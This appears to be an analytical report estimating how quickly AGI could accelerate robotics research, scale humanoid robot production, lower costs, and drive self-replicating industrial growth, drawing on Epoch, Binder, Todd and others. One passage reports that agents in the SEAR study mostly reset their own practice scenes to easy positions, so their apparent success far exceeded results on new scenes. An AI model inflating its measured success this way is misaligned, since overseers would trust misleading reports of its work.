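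*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of AI agents as robotics researchers. People first helped the agents set safety limits and build automatic ways to reset the scene and recognise success. The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, running experiments on real two-armed robots and copying good ideas from one another. They developed controllers that could put pins into a box with 4-millimetre holes and cut a zip tie, with success rates of up to 99% when allowed eight retries. The success rate for a single try could be much lower.

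All three agents the team tested could push a T-shaped block into position in simulation. On the real robot, two of them failed because friction and the block's movement varied between trials.

*ENPIRE* also provides a rare measurement of how much parallel testing speeds up research. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times the resources therefore made the research roughly two and a half times as fast. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly 200 robots. A large company could afford that many, but the estimate is based on only two tasks. The robots also spent more of their time idle as the group grew, because the agents were busy reading one another's results. An AGI might coordinate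 better and get a larger speed-up from the same number of robots.

Success during this kind of research can be misleading. In *SEAR*, agents practised on real robots for up to 12 hours per task and could stop early after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached ten in a row. When a person set up ten new scenes for each of the resulting programs, only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four each. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and had rarely set up difficult starting positions.

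None of this yet amounts to robots that get better at improving themselves. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most systems improve how they perform tasks, few change their own method of improvement, and fewer still show that the change makes later improvement more effective. It also concludes that this is harder with physical robots than in simulation.

### A century of progress in a decade

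The most ambitious estimates of the speed-up come from arguments about research in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at closer to AI's rate. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows about ten-million-fold over the following decade, and they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need only about a 600-fold increase.

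That calculation already includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In symbols, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^0.75 × A^−2.4, where S is research effort and A is the current level of technology.

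MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for physical work by replacing S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is laboratories, equipment and physical labour. If P stays fixed, thinking has to increase about 80-fold, instead of about 21-fold, to make progress ten times as fast. AI's growth would still far exceed that.

The 0.3 in their formula means something very different from f = 0.3 in the simple model. In their formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Ten million times as much thinking, with no new equipment, would at first multiply the rate of progress by more than 4,000. In the simple model, no amount of thinking can make research more than 3.3 times as fast if f is 0.3 and k stays at 1. So the dispute is largely about whether thought can keep replacing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their figure on the share of American research spending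 that goes to labour, which is poor evidence about time in robotics because a durability test can cost very little and still take a year.

They acknowledge that some experiments have to happen one after another. In a footnote, they try a formula in which additional researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel. Ten million times as much research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%, which is still a thirteenfold increase. But they concede that their conclusion is no longer clear-cut, especially once ideas also become harder to find.

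Their conclusion is also about technology as a whole. They point out that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computing and similar fields moved fast enough. It could also happen without any progress in robot hands. They are still optimistic about robotics, because they see robot control as a matter of improving algorithms and think simulations could often replace physical experiments.

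#### Slow prototypes and wear

Optimism about AI speeding up robotics research is least secure for hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good robot hand needs six successive versions, each taking three months to design, two to make and one to test. The project takes 36 months. If AGI makes design instant, it takes 18. If the workshop can also make twenty variants at a time, and engineers learn as much from three rounds as they would have from six, it takes nine. Adding more variants would help less and less, because engineers need to see what broke in one round before they can design the next.

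Wear tests are harder to shorten. Testing a hand for 20,000 hours would take about two years and three months, even running day and night. A hundred hands could accumulate 20,000 hours between them in just over eight days, which would reveal manufacturing faults and random breakages. But a tendon that begins to fray after 5,000 hours of use would still take about seven months of nonstop running to show the problem. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but then they have to know how the results relate to normal use.

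Manufacturers don't have to finish these tests before they sell anything, though. They could ship a hand after three months of testing, replace it when it wears out, and learn from the failures. That would make early robots more expensive to run without delaying them by years. Caution would cause longer delays in jobs where a broken finger could hurt someone, such as lifting patients.

#### Scarce laboratories

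AGI would create sudden demand for laboratories in every experimental science, and new test sites need equipment and technicians. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, digital scientists would quickly run into this limit, but robotics would also become the most profitable activity in the world at that point. Robotics would therefore probably be among the first fields to get more space and staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when experiments are scarce, it is worth putting enormous amounts of thought into choosing and analysing each one, and that people directed by AI could run many more of them. Robotics research would also be easier to expand than particle physics, for example, because a useful experiment may need only a table, two robot arms and some household objects.

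#### Fewer easy gains

Some parts of robotics research may already be giving diminishing returns. When BIRD compared six published methods of reward design on similar budgets, one was usually the best, but most of the other differences were too small to be reliable. Thousands of AI researchers inventing further variations on these methods might achieve little. They would have to move to different problems, such as touch sensing, where there may be more to discover but more of the work is physical.

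### What current measurements say about robotics

Most measurements of AI's effect on research concern s, the speedup in non-physical work. 80,000 Hours puts the productivity gain for researchers at leading AI companies at perhaps 3% to 30%, and reports that scientists who used AI in 2024 produced about 30% more papers than similar scientists who didn't. Those figures are for older models. METR later estimated a larger effect, with Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast, but in a field whose experiments run on computers. If s were 1.9 in robotics and the physical work went no faster, ten years of research with 30% of the time spent on physical work (f = 0.3) would still take 6.7 years.

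A paper count is an even weaker guide, since AI may speed up writing papers more than it speeds up getting results. There is little evidence about k beyond the two tasks in *ENPIRE*, both of which involved training existing robots. Neither *ENPIRE* nor the *Project Fetch* trials measured how long it takes to develop a new robot hand, run it through thousands of hours of work and fix what breaks.

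## How many robots could be built and put to work in the first years?

Once a robot can do a person's job, companies would have to build it in large numbers, at first mostly with human workers. Estimates of annual production range from a few million humanoids to a billion. The most detailed is in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. It assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks and estimates how quickly ordinary companies with human managers could make them. It mostly leaves out robots that build other robots, which would matter more once many robots were in use.

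### Current production

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made the following numbers of robots in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

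If the humanoid trend continued, output would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust it to continue, because doubling is easy when an industry makes only a few thousand machines, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They rely more on the trend for quadrupeds, which already do inspection and security work. Chinese makers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

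Counts for 2026 vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year (WAM, 2026, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*), while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, 2026, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The two research firms expect 50,000 to 60,000 for the whole year, which would be three to four times Epoch's figure for 2025. At that rate, output is still doubling every six or seven months.

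### How fast production grew in past emergencies

If a robot could replace a manual worker, demand for robots would be far higher than it is today. To see how much faster production might then grow, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when governments suddenly wanted as much of some complex product as industry could make. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped.

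| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
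| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière consider a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant range. In their scenario, the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises that to about 3.5-fold, and a speed-up of 2.2 to about 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

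The comparison with wartime production could make this estimate too high or too low. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have more money to spend on clearing bottlenecks. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and perhaps nobody would have that power over robot production. The method also applies a speed-up seen in large industries to one that has only just started. For these reasons, Denain and Rivière also examined what a manufacturer would need.

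### Factories and workers

A company in China can build a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more common. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai started trial production eight months after construction began. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

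Chinese companies make about 97% of the world's humanoid robots, and in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and parts on security grounds (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, 2026). If the ban lasts, American employers could wait considerably longer than Chinese ones for the same kind of robot.

Finding enough workers would not be a serious obstacle to making robots. Denain and Rivière start from Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet of floor space and is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make about 60% of that. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them another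 40,000 to 120,000. Most of these jobs need little advanced skill, so companies could train the staff while the plants were being built.

### The shortage of reducers

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

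Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that goes into one fairly simple humanoid. Planetary reducers, for example, carry the load in joints such as the hip. The world makes 3 million of them a year and each robot uses 6, so there are enough for 500,000 robots a year. The table gives the results for the scarcest parts.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current world output |
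|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, which measure turning force | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

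These limits are theoretical maximums, because reaching them would require other industries to give up all the parts they now use. Still, half a million humanoids is about 30 times the number made in 2025, so the supply of reducers does not limit production today.

Better hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a robot without very dexterous hands, but Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most makers adopted similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If that tripling applied to every type of reducer, the limit would drop from 500,000 robots to about 170,000. Finger reducers are also much smaller than other reducers, so existing factories might not be able to supply them. If Brooks is right that useful robots need much better hands, we should expect slower production as well as a longer capability lag.

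But reducer makers can expand. The parts must be accurate to within micrometres, which is demanding but doesn't require the clean rooms that chip factories have. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and they think a shock could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

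### Epoch's estimate for the end of 2030

Factories and reducers both take time, so Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of the first year after the shock building capacity. That leaves about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production before the end of 2030. They reach these yearly rates of production for that date:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck or effort |
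|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Even the plausible number of humanoids would do only a small share of the world's manual labour. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, at a third of human speed does about 47 hours of human work a week, slightly more than one full-time job. Ten million of them would do the work of about 12 million people, or 35 million if they worked at human speed. Billions of people do physical jobs, so three years after the shock, humanoids would be doing perhaps 1% of that work. Robot arms and wheeled machines would add to this, and many would be easier to make because they have fewer joints.

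### A billion robots a year

Carl Shulman's estimate is at least a hundred times higher. In his interview with Patel, he said the industrial robot industry has revenue of tens of billions of dollars, while the car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year and takes in more than $2 trillion. If converted car plants produced the same mass of machinery as they do now, he said, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. That works out at 90 kilograms per robot if each car weighs 1,500 kilograms.

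Shulman acknowledges that car plants don't make robot hands, which he calls probably the scarcest part of a robot body. He thinks companies make few of them partly because no software can use them well, and expects production to grow once such software exists. He cites as a precedent American industry in the Second World War, which converted to military production over several years without "superhuman intelligence and management at every step". This time, he expects AI to manage the conversion and direct the workers.

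Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He starts with 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. At 80 kilograms per robot, the same weight would make about 1.7 billion robots. He halves that because conversion would be inefficient, and concludes that the car industry could reach about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He thinks growth would probably be much slower without car plants. If output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did for many years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years.

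Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave two guesses in the discussion of Todd's post, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. With people in charge and a wartime level of effort, he guessed that robot production could go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving regulations, he guessed that the same increase could take about one year.

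His five-year guess doesn't follow from his own evidence. He recalled that production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two of the war, then roughly doubled each year. If robot production grew tenfold in each of two years and then doubled in each of the next three, it would go from 10,000 to 8 million. To reach a billion, it would have to grow tenfold in all five years, and Todd pointed out in reply that wartime production never grew quite that fast. Eight million is within Denain and Rivière's plausible range, but their range is for three years of growth from a much larger industry.

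### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the difference is that Epoch's figures are for three years after the shock and Todd's are for about five. If production grew for two more years as fast as American fighter plane production did, at 2.8-fold a year, Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million humanoids would become about 40 to 80 million, which is still less than a tenth of a billion.

A bigger disagreement is whether weight is a good measure of what a factory can make. A car is mostly large pieces of metal, glass and plastic, while a humanoid has dozens of motors, gears and sensors in a much smaller body. Making a billion humanoids from Epoch's parts list would take about 2,000 times the current output of planetary reducers. A car plant's steel presses can't make those reducers, although companies that make car gears could presumably convert some of their machines.

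Readers raised much the same objection with Todd. One thought that a kilogram of robot might need twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, which would only halve the estimate. Another argued that cars tolerate much larger errors than robots, that every robot would need its joints tested and calibrated before sale, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Answering a similar doubt, Kokotajlo said that cars and humanoids contain the same basic kinds of component and need similar precision, and that Tesla makes both. The reducer figures suggest that he is right about the kind of manufacturing but too optimistic about the quantity.

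Other supposed shortages look less serious. One participant in the discussion suggested that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. Todd puts a robot's power use at about 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour battery would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours. A billion of these would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, and the world already makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. Battery production would have to slightly more than double, unless robots needed much bigger batteries or several sets each.

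The estimates also rest on different assumptions about who runs the expansion. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers throughout. Todd guesses that superintelligent help could make it 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that studies decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics, and in a week produces a plan for refitting factories. People would then take six months to carry out the plan, and by the end the factories would be making a million robots a year.

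Kokotajlo's main evidence that management matters so much is that SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as Blue Origin under the same physical constraints. This is fair evidence about a single company, but weaker evidence about a whole industry. SpaceX's orders for machine tools and materials are small relative to the economy, whereas a thousandfold increase in gear production would require more gear-cutting machines than are available, so those machines would have to be built first. Kokotajlo's one-year guess also starts from superintelligence, which could arrive some time after AGI.

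Epoch's range is probably too low for a world with AGI, because AGI could find suppliers, design production lines and train staff much faster than people do. The billion-robot estimates show that the world handles enough material, but they don't show that it could make the parts in five years. Producing tens of millions of humanoids annually after three years would be remarkable, and reaching a billion probably wouldn't be possible until robots were doing much of the building.

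Companies might expand reducer production before they had a finished robot, though, since almost any design with legs and arms would need reducers.

### What each robot would cost

Manufactured goods usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Todd assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year, and that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. After n doublings, the cost is

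$100,000 × 0.8ⁿ.

Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024, to about 10 million robots a year, and reduce the cost of each to about $10,700. Reaching a billion a year takes between 16 and 17 doublings in total, which would reduce the cost to about $2,500. Todd's estimate is similar, at $2,000. He supposes that a humanoid might eventually cost $1,000 because it contains about a tenth as much material as a car, then doubles that figure because precise joints may remain hard to make.

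The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production. Todd notes estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. Ten doublings would reduce the cost to about $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%. Robots might also improve as production grew, and a buyer might then pay the same price for a better hand. A Unitree G1 already sells for about $16,000, close to what Todd expects after ten doublings, but it can't do most of a manual worker's job.

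A $10,000 robot that worked nonstop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds about another 40 cents for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to fall by two-thirds each year, to below 2 cents after six years. He concludes that a humanoid would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run.

Maintenance could cost more than that. One reader of *Once robots can do physical jobs* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for an average American car. It would need about 22 times as much maintenance. If maintaining a car normally costs 10% of its price each year, maintaining the hard-driven car would cost 220%. At that rate, a $10,000 robot would need about $2.50 of repairs per hour of work. Todd accepted that the true hardware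 costs might be twice his estimate. A robot that cost $3 an hour would still be far cheaper than most workers in rich countries, provided it worked at a similar speed.

Finding enough repair technicians might be harder than paying them. The same reader described flights to the factory city of Monterrey in Mexico on which most passengers seemed to be technicians going to service automated equipment. If each robot needed two hours of repair a week, ten million robots would require 500,000 full-time technicians, several times the number of people needed to build and staff the factories. Todd expects robot repair shops to become as common as car repair shops. An AI could guide inexperienced people through the repairs, but the shops would still need premises and spare parts.

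### What each extra nine is worth

Once built, robots still have to be reliable enough to use, and a success rate that sounds high can be too low for practical work. The table shows what different rates would mean for a robot that does one operation every 50 seconds, about the pace of Figure's robot at BMW. The last column assumes a 20-step job in which every step must succeed on the first try.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 operations | Average time between failures | Chance of completing a 20-step job |
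|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 8 minutes | 12% |
| 99% | 10 | 1.4 hours | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 14 hours | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 139 hours | 99.8% |

Each extra nine in the success rate cuts failures by a factor of ten. If a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, one person could look after fewer than two robots at 90%, about 16 at 99% and more than 160 at 99.9%. A 99% success rate may be enough in a laundry, but a target such as 99.99% makes sense on a production line where one dropped part stops everyone else, or in a building with no one nearby to help.

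China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require much less. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and at least 85% for soft or fragile objects. E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, who helped lead the drafting, says these figures are minimums. He expects the use of humanoids to grow rapidly in some applications between 2028 and 2030.

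Robots would not have to get every movement right the first time. A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and failures are independent, the robot would succeed within four attempts 99.99% of the time. But retrying doesn't help once the robot has broken a glass, and a robot that has misunderstood the scene may fail the same way every time. AGI would be good at noticing such a mistake and trying something else.

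### Safety rules for robots that can fall over

A factory can usually make a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore writing a new safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that work officially began in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and should lead to publication around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation trade association, described three years as fast for a standard.

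ISO standards are voluntary, but companies have to meet them when customers or regulators ask for certification. Until this one exists, makers of walking robots will find it harder to show that people can safely work beside them. Other rules cover only part of the problem. A separate international standard, described in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, so it mostly measures performance. China's new standards recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres a second near people, about half strolling speed.

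Research has the same gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, and key standards had not kept up with the technology.

These delays mainly affect robots with legs. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power, and standards for such machines already exist. If certifying humanoids took too long, employers could use wheeled robots wherever floors were flat, which includes most factories and warehouses. Robots would take longer to start working on stairs, on building sites and in cluttered homes.

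### How slowly Waymo and Starship have spread

Robotaxis are the best-known example of a working robot that has taken many years to spread. Brooks saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates in 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). It provided 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before. In September 2026 it provided 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive.

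The business is also expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. In the third quarter, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion, or $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

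Driving may be an unusually hard case, because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone. Starship Technologies' six-wheeled delivery robots weigh about 35 kilograms and travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour, so their mistakes do little damage. They have spread slowly too. The company started in 2014 and had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*. The fleet doubled about every 20 months. Over that period, the company says, the number of times per kilometre that staff had to help a robot fell by about 87%.

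By June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) had more than 3,000 robots in over 300 locations and had made more than 10 million deliveries. It plans to have 12,000 robots by 2027, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*, which would mean a fourfold increase in a year and a half at most. Starship probably took so long to reach a few thousand robots because delivering a pizza earns very little; danger to the public can't explain the delay. The company says it is only now close to a cost of under £1 per delivery, so for most of its history each new robot brought little or no profit.

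Brooks argues from such cases that even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. The technology journalist Timothy Lee also expects a long delay. But in Brooks's examples, people had to learn each new technology and reorganise their work around it, and AGI would make both easier.

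### Would AGI shorten the adoption lag?

Much of the cost of installing a robot comes from desk work. Someone has to study the workplace, choose the equipment, program the movements and connect the robot to the company's other systems. An AGI could do all of this for thousands of workplaces at once, and could do much of the mapping and programming that Binder blames for Waymo's slow expansion. A robot that understood spoken instructions would also need much less preparation.

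AGI could also take over much of the hidden labour behind today's robots. Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents, staff who send instructions to a confused car, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. The first two groups work remotely, so an AI that met the definition of AGI could do their jobs. Only the gig workers have to be at the car. Brooks also says that each robot food delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. AGI could replace the operator but not the loader.

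Larger profits would also help, though more with production than with adoption. Todd expects robot makers to earn profit margins of 90% to 99% at first. Suppose a robot costs $1 an hour to own and run and does the work of someone paid $25. While robots are scarce, its maker can charge nearly $25, which leaves the employer little profit and little reason to hurry. But the maker would have a strong incentive to make adoption easy. It could rent robots by the hour, install them at its own expense and pay for any damage, which Starship could not have afforded when it charged £1 a delivery.

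Gathering evidence of safety would take longer. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in N trials takes about 3N trials without it happening. To show that a robot drops fewer than one part in 10,000, its maker needs about 30,000 operations without a drop. A hundred robots, each doing one operation every 50 seconds, could finish those in a little over four hours. To show that robots seriously injure someone less than once in 10 million hours, the maker needs about 30 million hours without a serious injury. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take five months. A large fleet could gather this evidence quickly, but someone would have to allow it to operate before the evidence existed.

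Regulators and the public might refuse to let robots do some jobs. Todd expects institutions to require robots to outperform people in some jobs, as they already require of self-driving cars, and he thinks a strong backlash could lead to bans on many uses of robots. AGI could write the safety documents in an afternoon, but people from 17 countries would still have to agree on the safety standard.

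Robots would probably be adopted soonest in the factories that make robots and their parts. The makers own these buildings, so they can keep the public out and put barriers around the machines. They also know the robots better than any customer does, so they could tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

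## How fast would robots multiply once they build robots?

As long as people make the robots, the number of workers and factories limits production. Once robots can do the manual work in those factories, and in the mines, foundries and power stations that supply them, each batch of robots can help make a larger batch. Estimates of the robot doubling time, the time it takes the stock of robots and supporting machines to double, range from a few months to about two years. The difference compounds, so over ten years a stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

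### Why a robot can't simply copy itself

A robot that assembles another robot needs motors and gears. The gears are cut by a machine that another factory built from steel, and the steelworks needs ore, electricity and its own machinery. If the number of robots doubled every year while steel output stayed the same, the new robots would soon have nothing to assemble. So the whole network of mines, factories, power plants and machines has to expand together. An industrial explosion is the accelerating physical growth that would begin when this network could expand without human labour.

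Today's network can't do this because nobody can manufacture workers. As Binder points out, extra factories would have no one to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. With robot workers, the network could use far more of its output to expand.

### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value of American manufacturing's buildings and equipment with the sector's value added, which is its yearly sales minus what it buys from other companies. The capital is worth about twice the yearly value added. Much of the value added now goes to wages, but if robots did the work, companies could spend all of it on new capital, and would match the existing stock in about two years. (Davidson and Hadshar's page gives the sums in billions of dollars, but it must mean trillions,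 because Binder's official data put all private buildings and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion.)

Their adjustments reduce the two years to roughly one. There are at least two good reasons to go below two years. Most plants stand idle for part of the week, and new equipment can start producing before the two years are over. If capital produces new capital worth half its value each year, and the new capital goes straight to work, the total doubles in 1.4 years.

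The second method starts from a single robot. If a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year (8,000 hours at $30 an hour), its work pays for another robot in five months. But doubling production quickly requires building a whole new factory first, and a robot's price covers only a small part of a factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over many years of production.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $20,000 of a robot's $100,000 price pays for a tenth of the factory capacity needed to make one robot a year. The full capacity then costs $200,000. Doubling both the robots and the factories in about a year takes $280,000 per robot, made up of $200,000 for the factory capacity and $80,000 for the robot's other costs. A robot that does $240,000 of work a year would cover that in 14 months, compared with five months for the robot's price alone. Davidson and Hadshar's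 second estimate also comes to roughly a year when they allow for factories.

Both methods use prices as a stand-in for physical production. The first covers manufacturing but not the mines and power stations that supply it, and the second depends heavily on what a robot costs. Binder's model covers the whole supply chain.

### Binder's input-output model

The model that Binder used to work out which jobs an industrial economy needs also shows how fast that economy could grow. He explains it in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It has four steps:

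1. For each of 398 American industries, look up what the industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace its workers with robots and computing. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees by running around the clock.
4. Assume that all output goes back into production, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

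In symbols, the last step looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is the goods that production uses up, such as steel and electricity. Dx is the replacements for worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve this kind of problem in the 1930s.

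Suppose there is only one industry, and each $100 of its yearly output uses up $45 of materials and $10 of replacement equipment and takes $75 of capital to produce. That leaves $45 to spend on new capital, so the capital grows at 45/75, or 60% a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.2 years.

Binder gets a similar result from the real tables, with the economy doubling every 1.2 years if plants keep their current hours. The table below shows how the result changes as he adds complications one at a time, with plants instead running day and night except for realistic maintenance breaks.

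| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The result isn't specific to the United States. Using coarser data and assuming free labour, Binder gets doubling times of 1.0 years for France, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, where most humanoids are made, but he expects somewhat faster growth there.

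The doubling time depends more on the robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at current hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Robots as slow as many of today's would have a similar effect. His August essay says a tenfold increase in cost would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the rise to 2.1 years.

### Construction delays

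Delays hold back a fast-growing economy because unfinished factories produce nothing. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could otherwise have more than doubled. But the average delay is shorter than the construction time, since the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. Binder estimates that a factory built in six months ties up its materials for about three months on average.

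A simple formula in the series' third part, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows the effect. If capital would grow at rate a without delays, and each new piece takes L years to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

With a = 0.8 and no delay, capital doubles in just over ten months. A half-year delay before new capital takes effect raises the doubling time to 14 months. In the full model, the economy doubles in about a year and a half, even though buildings take effect after two years and equipment after six months.

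### Why the first doubling takes several years

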